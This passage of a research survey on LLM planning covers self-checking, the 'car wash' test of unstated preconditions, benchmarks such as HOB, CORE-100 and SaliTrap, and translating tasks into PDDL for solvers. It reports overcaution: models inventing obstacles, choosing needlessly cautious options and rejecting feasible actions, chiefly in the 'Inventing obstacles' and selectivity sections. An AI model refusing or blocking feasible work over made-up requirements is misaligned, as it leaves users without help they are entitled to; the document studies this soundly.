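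If a checker approves every valid plan and 10% of invalid ones, and half of the attempts are valid, then 91% of the plans it approves will be valid. If only 4% of attempts are valid, which was GPT-4's unaided score on renamed Blocksworld, 29% of the approved plans will be valid. Real attempts aren't independent, and Bohnet and colleagues stopped after ten rounds, but the calculation shows why the same checker can be useful in one domain and poor in another.

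GPT-4o improved by 21 points when it checked complete plans in the DeepMind study, but the critic in the October 2026 study didn't help it. The DeepMind prompt supplied the rules and made the model write out each state, and a failed attempt used only computing time. The online critic judged one action at a time from a history that might not contain the current state, and its rejections used up the agent's limited calls. The results are therefore compatible, and self-checking seems to help only under fairly demanding conditions.

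Neither result gives the guarantee Kambhampati's group wants. Even with majority voting, about one in ten of Gemini's final plans for small Blocksworld problems was wrong. A verification program would catch every such mistake if its description of the domain was correct. Bohnet and colleagues reply that a perfect verifier is unrealistic for most planning tasks people care about. Nobody has a PDDL file for a family holiday, for example, so someone would first have to write down what each step requires.

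## Recognising preconditions that nobody stated

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four chatbots whether it was better to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. All four recommended walking. The car has to be at the car wash, so driving seems the obvious answer, and the question spread quickly online as a result.

As a planning problem, the trip looks like this:

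```
goal:          the car is clean
wash the car   requires:  person at car wash, car at car wash
walk           changes:   where the person is
drive          changes:   where the person is and where the car is
```

If the person walks to the car wash, the car stays at home by inertia, so it can't be washed. This is easy to work out once someone has written down that the car must be at the car wash, but the question leaves that out. Its most prominent detail is the short distance, which is usually a good reason to walk. To answer correctly, a model has to supply the missing requirement and give it priority over the distance.

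Wunderlich put the question to 53 models in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that gives developers access to such models. When asked once, 11 of the 53 chose driving. In ten further runs of each model, only five models chose driving every time, and 33 never did.

Some correct answers came with reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving because walking burns calories, which take energy to replace. In all ten later runs it gave much the same argument but recommended walking.

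Of 10,000 people who had to answer the same question by pressing one of two buttons, 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some of the others may have answered carelessly, but it would be wrong to assume that nearly everyone gets this right.

The original car wash question is probably no longer a useful test. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, company researcher Marina Danilevsky claims that models have learned the answer from online discussions. IBM gives no test results to support this, but it is plausible, so researchers need new questions with the same structure.

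### Distance against the requirement

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied seven open-weight models, for which they could calculate the exact probability of each answer. They placed the label "Final:" straight after the question, so the models had to answer without writing any reasoning, and computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee, where distance should decide the answer. The table shows five of the seven models.

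| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving for coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B's scores make walking about 4,400 times as likely as driving when the trip is for coffee 10 metres away, and about 130 times as likely when it is to a car wash at the same distance. The purpose of the trip affected the scores, but far too little to change the model's answer.

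In all seven models, the preference for walking changed with distance in nearly the same way for coffee and for the car wash, but it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount. Li and colleagues conclude that needing the car at the car wash shifts the decision without determining it. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but mainly because it barely preferred walking even for coffee 10 metres away.

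A sloping curve isn't a mistake in itself. Someone who knows that the car has to be there could reasonably be surer about driving 10 kilometres than 50 metres, because the distance is a second reason to drive. The score only has to stay below zero, which a large enough constant shift can achieve. In another test, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper business that didn't offer the service the customer needed. Five of six models made the right choice at every price.

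These scores were obtained without written reasoning, which also limits what they show. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even when the shop was 100 kilometres away, and it presumably would not recommend that after reasoning in writing.

### Five kinds of missing requirement

Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how common the problem is. Its 500 prompts about everyday decisions include 142 basic scenarios, each with a tempting cue and an unstated requirement. The rest are variations and controls. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded the answers. The table shows average accuracy on the 142 basic scenarios.

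| Type of requirement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The shop has to be open | 81.7% |

Presence was the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model to pass the distance test, got 32% of the presence prompts right, and in Wunderlich's test it chose driving in one of ten runs. Its success in the distance test evidently didn't carry over to similar questions, or even to the same question in another format.

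Accuracy was also lower when the cue was stronger. Across 19 scenarios with three versions each, it averaged 84% with a weak cue, 76% with a moderate one and 70% with a strong one. This is consistent with two opposing influences on the answer, where the more prominent one often determines it.

HOB also includes 141 rewritten prompts in which the requirement no longer applies. One asks about going to the car wash to pick up a gift card, which is easy to do on foot. Average accuracy fell to 74% on the rewritten prompts, which suggests some models had been choosing the cautious option regardless of the details. But the rewrites often changed much else in the prompt, so the drop may have other causes.

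### Pairs that differ by one edit

Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of questions, to make the comparison fair. The two questions in a pair never differ in length by more than two words. In one pair, the only difference is that "couch" becomes "lamp", and the sensible choice depends on that word because a couch is far too heavy to carry.

Let p_A be the probability that a model chooses the cautious option when the requirement applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses this option after the edit has removed the requirement. The cautious option is the one that the requirement would demand, such as driving. Selectivity is the difference:

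S = p_A − p_R

GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in 92% of cases where it was necessary and 31% of cases where it wasn't, so its selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in 99.3% and 11.7% of these cases, respectively, so its selectivity is 0.876. The models differ by only about 8 points when caution is necessary, but by 27 points in selectivity.

A model that always answers "drive" would get a perfect score on a test containing only car wash questions. But its selectivity would be zero, because p_A and p_R would both be 1. A model that answers by tossing a coin would also have a selectivity of zero.

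GPT-5.4 was right in 92% of cases where the requirement applied and 69% of cases where it didn't, an average of about 80.5%. Testing only the first kind of case would overstate its accuracy by about 11 points. This happens whenever a model adds an unnecessary requirement more often than it misses a real one, and all ten models that Li and colleagues tested did so.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A on presence questions |
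|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

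Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it ranks fourth on selectivity because it chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases that did not require it.

The last column shows that the original problem remains. GPT-5.4 missed a requirement only on the 16 presence questions, where it chose the cautious option less than half the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models chose driving in only 46% of their answers. Models may have learned the answer to the viral question by July 2026, when these results were collected, but many still didn't apply the same idea to tyres.

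Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human reference is optimistic, because the raters' own answers determined which questions were kept. Five raters judged each version of a question, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on each version and their preferred option changed between the two. The raters' selectivity on the remaining questions therefore had to be at least 0.6, however people in general would have answered. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead of 0.009 is well within the margin of error, so the result doesn't show that it is more selective than people.

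Selectivity also gives equal weight to errors that differ in seriousness. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little petrol, but the driver still gets the card. Walking to the car wash without the car achieves nothing. Someone who mainly wants plans that work might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6 to a slightly more selective model that sometimes misses a real requirement.

### Prompts that bring the requirement to mind

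In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, independent researcher Jo (2026) tried to fix the car wash error by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the question 20 times under each of six conditions.

| System prompt | Answers recommending driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
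| Role and user profile | 6 of 20 |
| Role and STAR | 17 of 20 |
| Role, STAR and user profile | 19 of 20 |
| Role, STAR, user profile and further background | 20 of 20 |

STAR (situation, task, action, result) is a method job applicants use to structure interview answers. The prompt made the language model describe each part in turn. The user profile gave the car's model and recorded that the car was parked in the driveway.

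Giving the model these facts helped much less than making it write down the goal. With STAR and no profile, the model described the task in terms of the car, for example as getting the car to the car wash, in all 17 correct answers, and in terms of the person in the three wrong ones. The increase from 6 to 17 correct answers is unlikely to be due to chance, but the further rise to 19 and then 20 is only three answers and could easily be due to chance.

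Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), put STAR into the system prompt of a real interview-coaching product. That prompt was more than 60 lines long, compared with about 10 in the first study. The model was now Claude Sonnet 4.6, which recommended driving in all 100 trials with the short STAR prompt. With the long prompt, it did so in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

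Jo thinks the order of the answer caused the problem. The long prompt includes the instruction to "lead with specifics", which may encourage the model to give its conclusion first. In one separate manual test, the model first recommended walking, then worked through STAR, stated that the car had to be there, and recommended driving in its last line.

This explanation is reasonable, but the long prompt differs in other ways too. It casts the model as a job candidate in an interview and asks for answers of 30 to 60 words. Jo also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the perfect score with the short prompt may be partly due to the newer model. Both studies cover a single question and models from one company.

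Neither study includes a question where walking is the right answer. STAR may have helped Sonnet notice what the task required, or it may have made Sonnet more inclined to recommend driving. Asking about the gift card under the same prompts would have helped distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison on CORE-100 with four models and three general prompts. The prompts were to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and to break the goal into steps or resources. The only statistically reliable improvement among the 12 combinations was a 0.04 increase in DeepSeek R1's selectivity with the prompt to break down the goal.

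Listing conditions slightly reduced GPT-5.4's selectivity. It raised p_A by 0.004 and p_R by 0.049, so the model became more cautious without getting noticeably better at spotting real requirements. A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, raised DeepSeek R1's p_R by 0.31 but hardly changed its p_A. A test made up only of questions like the original car wash one would not have shown this increase in p_R.

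On HOB, the same instruction to list conditions had raised the share of all 500 prompts that GPT-5.4 answered correctly every time from 66% to 75%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51% to 58%. Despite this overall gain, Llama's score fell from 67% to 57% on the prompts where a requirement applied. GPT-5.4 improved both on those prompts and on the rewrites without a requirement, so extra caution can't explain its gain.

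The answer format may explain part of this disagreement. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line of the response, whereas HOB allows free answers. If the researchers kept that format when they tested the prompts, a model without hidden reasoning had to choose before it could list any conditions. Jo blames this same order for the failures with the long prompt. The order would also help explain why GPT-5.4's p_A barely rose under any of the four prompts, even though the model was still missing half of the presence requirements.

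*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), by three of the same researchers, reports far more harm from prompting. Four similar prompts widened the gap between accuracy with and without the requirement by an average of 0.44 to 0.47, while accuracy with the requirement rose by at most 0.04. The researchers used a different version of the questions, so these figures can't be combined with the CORE-100 results above. Both papers find little benefit from the prompts, but their estimates of the harm differ so much that its size remains uncertain.

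### Knowing a requirement and using it

A model might fail the car wash question because it doesn't know that the car has to be there, or because it knows this but doesn't use it. In SIMMER's kitchen, for instance, GPT-5.4 avoided much more contamination once the prompt mentioned the hazards.

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues looked for more evidence of knowledge that models have but don't use. Their SaliTrap benchmark has 1,145 requests that are impossible to fulfil, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Each request also contains an average of six numbers, such as prices and distances, which can lead the model to start calculating. A model passes only if it points out the impossibility and doesn't carry on with the task. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the 12 models, at 54.8%, and eight models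 scored below 30%.

These scores don't indicate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests repeatedly and kept versions that at least one of a group of strong models, including Claude Opus 4.7, got wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a less adversarial set of 500 everyday questions, each with two options, one tempting but unworkable. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

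SaliTrap's more useful finding is that models often mention that a request is impossible and carry on anyway. GLM-5.1 did this on 44% of the requests. Wu and colleagues report that when GLM-5.1 mentioned the problem, it still complied 86% of the time, but their calculation leaves out every answer in which it mentioned the problem and declined. Including those answers lowers the rate to about 56%, which is still high.

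When the researchers asked four models about the same impossibilities without the surrounding story and numbers, over 90% of these failures disappeared. They take this as evidence that the story suppresses knowledge the models have. But they retested only cases in which a model had already mentioned the problem, so it clearly had the relevant knowledge. The experiment doesn't show whether models had that knowledge when they never mentioned the problem, as in most wrong answers to the car wash question.

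Li, Krishnan and Padman trained probes to predict from the activations of two open models whether a question contained a hidden requirement. On scenarios the probes hadn't seen in training, they were right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. This suggests that both models encode this distinction before answering, although a probe can pick up information that doesn't affect the answer.

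To test whether this information affects the answer, the researchers took activations from a version of the question that states the requirement and inserted them into the model as it processed the original version. This moved Qwen3-14B strongly towards the right answer but had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B. They conclude that GPT-OSS-20B represents the requirement but doesn't use it when choosing an answer. The model may instead use the requirement at a different layer or position in the text from the one they changed.

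SaliTrap also has the weakness that paired questions are meant to avoid. Every request in it is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Three short prompts, including one telling the model to check first whether a task is feasible, substantially raised the scores of the two models that received them, but the benchmark can't show whether the prompts also made those models object to feasible requests. *BrainBench*, by Tang (2026), has 100 trick questions, including one about walking or driving to return a rental car, and it also scores each question on its own. The best model got 80.3%, but this score doesn't measure how often the model would find a trick in an ordinary question.

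### Inventing obstacles

When models check for hidden requirements, they can infer ones that don't exist. On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 usually chose the cautious option in both versions of 19 pairs. There was no pair in which it usually chose the easy option both times. GPT-4o-mini made this mistake more explicitly in Wu and Liu's tests, where it invented preconditions and rejected actions that were possible. The CORE-100 choices are harder to interpret, because a model may choose to drive to buy a gift card without treating walking as impossible.

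A model that grades answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 responses, using notes that described the requirement from the original version of each question. For the edited questions, where the requirement no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Without the notes, it graded all 480 responses correctly, so describing a requirement to a model can evidently lead it to apply that requirement where it doesn't apply.

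Giving the model a long list of preconditions would fix the viral car wash question but wouldn't solve the qualification problem. The list could start with the car being at the car wash, the car wash being open and the driver having money to pay. Anyone describing how to wash a car would include the car's location, which is the precondition the viral question depends on. But however long the list is, something missing from it, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, could still stop the wash.

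Many preconditions also have exceptions, so a longer list can make a model wrong more often. Li and colleagues had to drop several questions from CORE-100 because of such exceptions. One question assumed that household bleach is unsuitable for a swimming pool, but people can use it to chlorinate the water. Others assumed that jewellers don't replace watch batteries and that urgent-care clinics don't treat simple fractures, but many do.

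The tyre shop in their distance test has a similar problem. The customer has a flat tyre and lives 80 metres from the shop, and the researchers count driving as correct because the car has to be there. But HOB uses driving on a flat tyre as its example of an action whose precondition doesn't hold. A sensible person might take off the wheel and carry it to the shop, or walk over and ask the mechanic to fetch the car.

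Even the answer to the original question has exceptions. If the owner left the car at the car wash this morning, they should walk. If a mobile car-washing service is coming to the house, nobody needs to go anywhere, unless it rains and the service cancels.

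## Translating descriptions into formal languages and using a solver

If a planner's description of washing a car requires the car to be at the car wash, the planner will never recommend walking there. Nor will it forget along the way where the car is, because a program carries every unaffected fact forward. Many researchers therefore split the work. A language model reads the English and writes a domain description, an initial state and a goal in a formal language, and a planner, a plan validator or an answer set solver does the reasoning. (In ProRAC, by contrast, the model does the projection itself.)

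### From an English sentence to rules

Take the sentence "The arm can move a block onto another block if nothing is on top of either." A model that translated it literally into PDDL might write this:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?from) (clear ?x) (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?to) (not (on ?x ?from))))
```

The file parses, and a planner can use it. Suppose again that A is on B, that B and C are on the table, and that the arm moves A onto C. The planner deletes "A is on B", adds "A is on C" and correctly applies inertia by keeping everything else as it was. But the description lacks two effects, that C stops being clear and that B becomes clear, so the planner could put a second block on C and can never move B.

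One repair is to add the two effects to the action, as in the PDDL version at the start of the report. Another is to use an action language to write the rule that the effects follow from. *LLM+AL* uses the action language BC+ and gives the effect, obstacle and constraint below for Blocksworld. The other two rules are in simplified notation.

```
effect:      move(B,L) causes loc(B)=L
inertia:     loc(B)=L persists by default
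obstacle:    nonexecutable move(B,L) if loc(B1)=B
constraint:  impossible loc(B1)=B & loc(B2)=B & B1≠B2
definition:  clear(B) holds exactly when no block has location B
```

The table compares what a solver derives from the two descriptions after the move.

| Fact | Literal PDDL file | Action-language rules |
|---|---|---|
| A is on C | True, listed effect | True, effect rule |
| A is on B | False, listed effect | False, a block has one location |
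| B is on the table | True, persists | True, inertia rule |
| C is clear | True, which is wrong | False, definition |
| B is clear | False, which is wrong | True, definition |

In an answer set program, the inertia rule could look like this:

loc(B, L, T+1) ← loc(B, L, T), not ¬loc(B, L, T+1)

In words, a block at L stays at L unless the program can prove that it is no longer there. As in Buccafurri and colleagues' version of the shooting story, inertia is a default that other rules can override. The effect rule puts A on C, and since a block has only one location, the program can prove that A is no longer on B. The inertia rule therefore doesn't keep A on B.

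The constraint can also block a move, as with the parking space that holds only one car. If a fourth block D is already on C, no rule causes D to move off, so the solver rules out moving A onto C.

But these five rules allow the arm to put a block on itself. Nothing is on C, so move(C, C) is executable and gives C the location C. If the goal is to have no blocks on the table, which is impossible in Blocksworld, the solver can return a three-move plan that leaves every block resting on itself. Ishay and Lee note that the full domain needs a few extra rules. One of them has to forbid moving a block onto itself, and the solver cannot detect that this rule is missing.

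### LLM+P and domain construction in 2023

In LLM+P, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in 2023, the language model wrote only the PDDL problem file, which contains the objects, the initial state and the goal. A planner then found the plan. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues explain in *PDDLCoder* (2026) that LLM+P needed a ready-made PDDL domain and a matching example in the prompt. Because the domain already defined the effects of each action, the model could get the initial state wrong but not those effects.

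In the same year, Lin Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 write the actions too, using feedback from a validator and people. According to Ishay and Lee, PDDL experts had to make many corrections by hand. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) add in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* that people also had to judge the finished domains' quality, which limited how much the researchers could test. Much of the later work tries to avoid one or both kinds of human help.

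### Where LLM+AL needed corrections

In *LLM+AL*, the model first declares the program's objects, fluents and actions. It then writes out relevant knowledge in English and translates it into rules and a query. Finally, it runs the program and revises it using the solver's output.

Ishay and Lee tested this on the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which a small boat has to take everyone across a river without cannibals ever outnumbering missionaries on either bank. They used the standard puzzle, 16 of McCarthy's 1998 variations, such as one where only one missionary and one cannibal can row, and 13 other puzzles, including versions of Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The table shows the state of the 30 programs before and after the model revised them.

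| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran | 7 | 26 |
| Programs with the right answer | 5 | 15 |
| Missing or malformed declarations | 29 | 8 |
| Missing rules | 16 | 12 |
| Rules adding a restriction the puzzle doesn't have | 5 | 5 |
| Rules that misstate part of the puzzle | 10 | 8 |

Revision removed nearly three quarters of the faulty declarations but only a quarter of the missing rules. An undeclared symbol produces an error message, whereas a missing rule usually doesn't. To find missing rules, the model writes small test queries and predicts the result of each. For example, it should be impossible to cross with more people than the boat can hold, so if the solver finds a way to do it, a rule is missing. These queries expose only the omissions that the model thinks to test for.

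LLM+AL solved 7 of the 17 missionaries and cannibals puzzles without help. OpenAI's o1-preview, which also wrote the programs for LLM+AL, solved 7 by itself. LLM+AL solved 8 of the 13 other puzzles, compared with 5 for o1-preview alone. For the ten missionaries and cannibals puzzles that LLM+AL failed, a person had to make between one and seven corrections each, 3.1 on average. In the variation with two rowers, for instance, the model had added a rule that the rowers couldn't be in the boat together.

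Being able to make these corrections is the method's main advantage in this experiment. Someone who spots a missing rule can add a line, and the solver then applies it everywhere. When ChatGPT-4 answered directly, Ishay and Lee pointed out its mistakes for 50 rounds without success. o1-preview might have responded better to such feedback. Whoever makes the corrections also has to know that the program is wrong, which is easier with a famous puzzle than with a new task.

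### Writing whole domains in 2026

Laule and colleagues' PDDLCoder writes both the domain file and the problem file from descriptions that name the actions but leave out their preconditions and effects. The model decides when to edit the files, run a syntax check or call a planner. It can also use a separate language model call to check whether the resulting plan makes sense given the English description. That call doesn't include the PDDL.

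The final test takes place in a separate simulated environment, which the model can't consult while writing. The table shows how many of 106 problems each method solved there. Each method used DeepSeek v4 Flash and ran once.

| Method | Ring and Peg (30) | All four domains (106) |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 28 | 95 |
| PDDLCoder without the reviewer | 12 | 73 |
| NL2Plan, an earlier translator | 10 | 48 |
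| VML_PDDL, an earlier translator | 10 | 37 |
| Direct planning, step by step | 29 | 79 |
| Direct planning with self-correction | 25 | 74 |

PDDLCoder solved 90% of the problems, a strong result given how brief the descriptions were. But the two earlier translators did much worse than asking the model directly for a plan, so using a solver doesn't by itself improve results. The approach also depends on a model that can write valid PDDL. With Llama 4 Scout, 99 of the 106 attempts failed to produce a syntactically valid pair of files.

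In Ring and Peg, which Laule and colleagues wrote for this test, a robot arm moves coloured rings between pegs. The description doesn't mention that a ring can't come off a peg while another ring is on top of it. Laule and colleagues report that models often left this constraint out of the file, so the planner moved rings from underneath others. Without the reviewer, 12 of 30 plans worked, compared with 29 of 30 when the same model planned directly, so the model could evidently take the stacking into account.

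Across all four domains, the planner found a plan from the files produced without the reviewer in 101 cases, and 28 of those plans failed in the environment. With the reviewer, 9 of 104 plans failed. A few of these failures may come from converting plans into the environment's action format, which spoiled about 2% of correct plans.

### Testing a translation against a reference

Running plans in an environment works only if somebody has built one. The alternative is to compare the generated file with a correct reference file, but a literal comparison is too strict. One file may call a block "b1" where the other calls it "red", and two goals can look different but mean the same thing. In a world with three blocks, "A is on B and B is on C" already implies that C is on the table and that A is clear, so a goal that lists these facts is equivalent to one that leaves them out.

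The Planetarium benchmark handles both problems. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes how Planetarium's program fills in the facts that a goal implies, turns each problem into a graph of objects and propositions, and checks whether the graphs are equivalent. Planetarium covers three domains and takes the domain file as given, so it tests translations of the initial state and goal, not of the actions.

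Rosa and colleagues used the Planetarium benchmark to test problem files written by GPT-4.1-mini. Their system accepted a file if it parsed, fitted the domain, led to a plan that passed the plan validator VAL, and passed a check by a language model critic. With one worked example in the prompt, the system accepted 58% of the 60 files, but only 42% of the 60 were equivalent to the reference. A fifth of all the files were accepted but not equivalent to the reference.

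For planning problems with durations and quantities, the system accepted 73% of the files and 7% matched. The comparison was stricter for these problems. It allowed for renaming but not for other equivalent ways of writing a problem, and it required the same quantity to be minimised or maximised, so a file can fail this test and still describe the task correctly. Rosa and colleagues saw the same general pattern with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

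The critic was the only check that compared the file with the English description, and it was unreliable. Rosa and colleagues judged 24 files by hand and found 17 faithful to the description. The critic rejected 8 of those 17 and approved 3 of the 7 unfaithful files. In three other domains, repair with feedback lowered the share of files matching the reference from 67% to 57% when the prompt contained no worked example.

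Comparing whole domains is harder, because two correct domains can divide the world into different facts. Oswald and colleagues therefore compare what the domains permit. For each test problem, a planner generates a set of plans under the reference domain and another under the new domain, and a validator checks each set against the other domain:

score = ½ × (share of reference plans valid in the new domain + share of new plans valid in the reference domain)

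Suppose the new domain lacks the precondition that the target block must be clear. Every reference plan is still valid in it, so the first share is 100%. But the planner can now put two blocks in the same place, so perhaps only 40% of its plans are valid in the reference domain, which gives a score of 70%. An invented precondition lowers the first share instead, because some of the reference plans are invalid in the new domain.

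The researchers tested three models on eight domains, some of them new, with 20 attempts at each. Without feedback, GPT-5-mini averaged 54%. The best average, 72%, came with feedback based on landmarks. A landmark is a set of actions, at least one of which must appear in every correct plan. If a plan reaches the goal without any of them, the domain contains a shortcut that shouldn't exist, so landmarks can expose a missing precondition.

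Oswald and colleagues emphasise that, with both kinds of feedback they tried, GPT-5-mini wrote at least one perfect-scoring version of each of the eight domains. But only 34 of 160 attempts scored perfectly, so about four in five still contained a detectable error. Even for Blocksworld, which appears widely online, only 5 of 20 attempts scored perfectly. The feedback also came from the reference domain, which someone who needs a new domain doesn't have. A perfect score covers only five test problems, so an omission that none of them exposes would go undetected. Larger models would probably do better.

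### Supplying the rules or leaving them to the model

*Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares a supplied domain with one the model writes itself. Their system, PDDL-MIND, answers questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. In a typical story, one person might move an object while another is out of the room.

The researchers wrote a small domain with seven actions, such as opening a container or telling somebody something. The domain's fluents include what each person has seen and heard. GPT-4o translates the story's opening into an initial state and the events into a list of actions. A program carries out the actions whose preconditions hold, skips the others and records every state. GPT-4o then answers the question from this record.

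| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied domain, program tracks the states | 88.3% | 88.8% | 80.0% |
| Parsed events, no tracking by program | 77.4% | 79.6% | 74.7% |
| Model writes its own domain | 74.9% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Scores rose by 5 to 11 points when the program tracked the states, even though the model had already parsed the events. This agrees with the evidence that models lose facts over a sequence of updates. When the model wrote the transition rules, scores were 10 to 13 points lower than with the full system, a drop about as large as the gain from tracking, or larger. The differences between the bottom two rows are small on the first two benchmarks and could be due to chance.

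Yi and colleagues interpret the bottom row as a failure to work out the rules of the world rather than to reason about beliefs. That seems right, although inventing its own vocabulary may also make a model's translation of the story less consistent.

Supplying the domain doesn't prevent errors in the rest of the translation. In one story, David opens a kitchen cabinet. GPT-4o had declared the cabinet a location, but the domain lets people open only containers, so the program rejected the action without warning and recorded that David had seen no cabinets. GPT-4o then had to work out David's goal from this record. In effect, the program handled inertia perfectly but missed an update. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from the full system on the first two benchmarks and traced 13 of them to errors like this in the record.

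### Rewriting the file as an agent explores

An agent in an unfamiliar building can't write a complete initial state. PDDL treats unlisted facts as false, so the planner works as if any door the agent hasn't found doesn't exist.

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with this in a game where an agent searches for a coin in nine rooms. A conservative model writes only observed facts into the file, plans as far as an unexplored room and revises the file when it gets there. An aggressive model guesses the missing connections, plans all the way to the coin and revises the file if an action fails. The two usually found the coin at similar rates. The aggressive approach had far more failed actions but needed about 40% fewer model calls when the prompt included statistics about the layout.

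The statistics were frequencies, such as one room being west of another 83% of the time. Basic PDDL can't express frequencies, so the model has to include the connection as a fact or leave it out. Huang and colleagues found that models treated the statistics nearly as facts. The statistics were accurate in every test, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm unreliable ones would do.

Revising the file also leaves part of the frame problem to the model. The planner handles persistence within a single plan, but the model has to carry facts over from one plan to the next. In one condition, the conservative approach scored lower because the model hadn't updated the agent's location in the file, so the planner computed a valid plan from the wrong room.

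### Omissions that a solver can't detect

A solver determines which facts persist and what follows from them, but only relative to the description it receives. If an action in the description lacks an effect that the goal depends on, the planner finds no plan, and somebody will probably investigate. A missing precondition or constraint is harder to notice because it usually makes a plan easier to find. If the description of washing a car omits the requirement that the car be at the car wash, the planner will recommend walking there, and a validator that uses the same description will accept the plan.

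Missing goals go unnoticed in the same way. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, imagine a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to use a credit card at the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account, and the user is charged overdraft fees. They removed goals from planning problems and asked models to recover them from the plan the user had in mind. Qwen3.5-27B found between 44% and 75% of the missing goals, depending on the domain. Other goals have no accurate translation into PDDL. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) includes 45 of these among its 90 test goals. For these, a model should report the problem instead of writing the nearest goal that PDDL allows.

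A language model may be able to supply what the description lacks. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) run a planner and then call Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the planner finds a plan, the model checks it against common sense. If the planner fails, the model looks for missing actions or preconditions that can't be met, and the planner runs again with the repaired description.

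In their example of a review, a robot fetches a beer from the fridge, opens it and puts it on the table. The planner's seven-step plan leaves the fridge open because the goal doesn't require it to be shut, and the model adds a step to close it. Only this kind of review could catch a missing precondition that had allowed the planner to produce a bad plan. But the system stores and returns the model's corrected plan without checking it with the planner or a validator, so that plan lacks the guarantee the solver was meant to provide.

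To demonstrate a repair, Bachner and Gamliel deleted the action that starts a microwave from a domain for heating soup. The planner reported that the problem had no solution, and the model correctly identified the missing action. Single demonstrations like these don't show how often the model would find a gap or invent one. The model also suggested a complete plan, which the researchers describe as correct, in which the robot opens the microwave, puts the soup in, turns the microwave on, and closes the door only after taking the soup out. A real microwave won't start with its door open, but a planner would accept the plan unless the description required the door to be shut.

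## What these errors mean for agents that act

A robot that tries to run a microwave with its door open just fails to heat the food. Agents that work with files, databases and cloud services can do more damage, because many of their commands succeed even when the agent's beliefs are wrong.

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a laptop by moving old photos to an external drive:

```
1. copy the photos to the external drive
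2. delete the photos from the laptop
```

Step 2 makes sense only if the copies exist. But the laptop doesn't require a copy before it deletes a file, so it will carry out step 2 whatever happened in step 1. The agent could cause harm in several ways:

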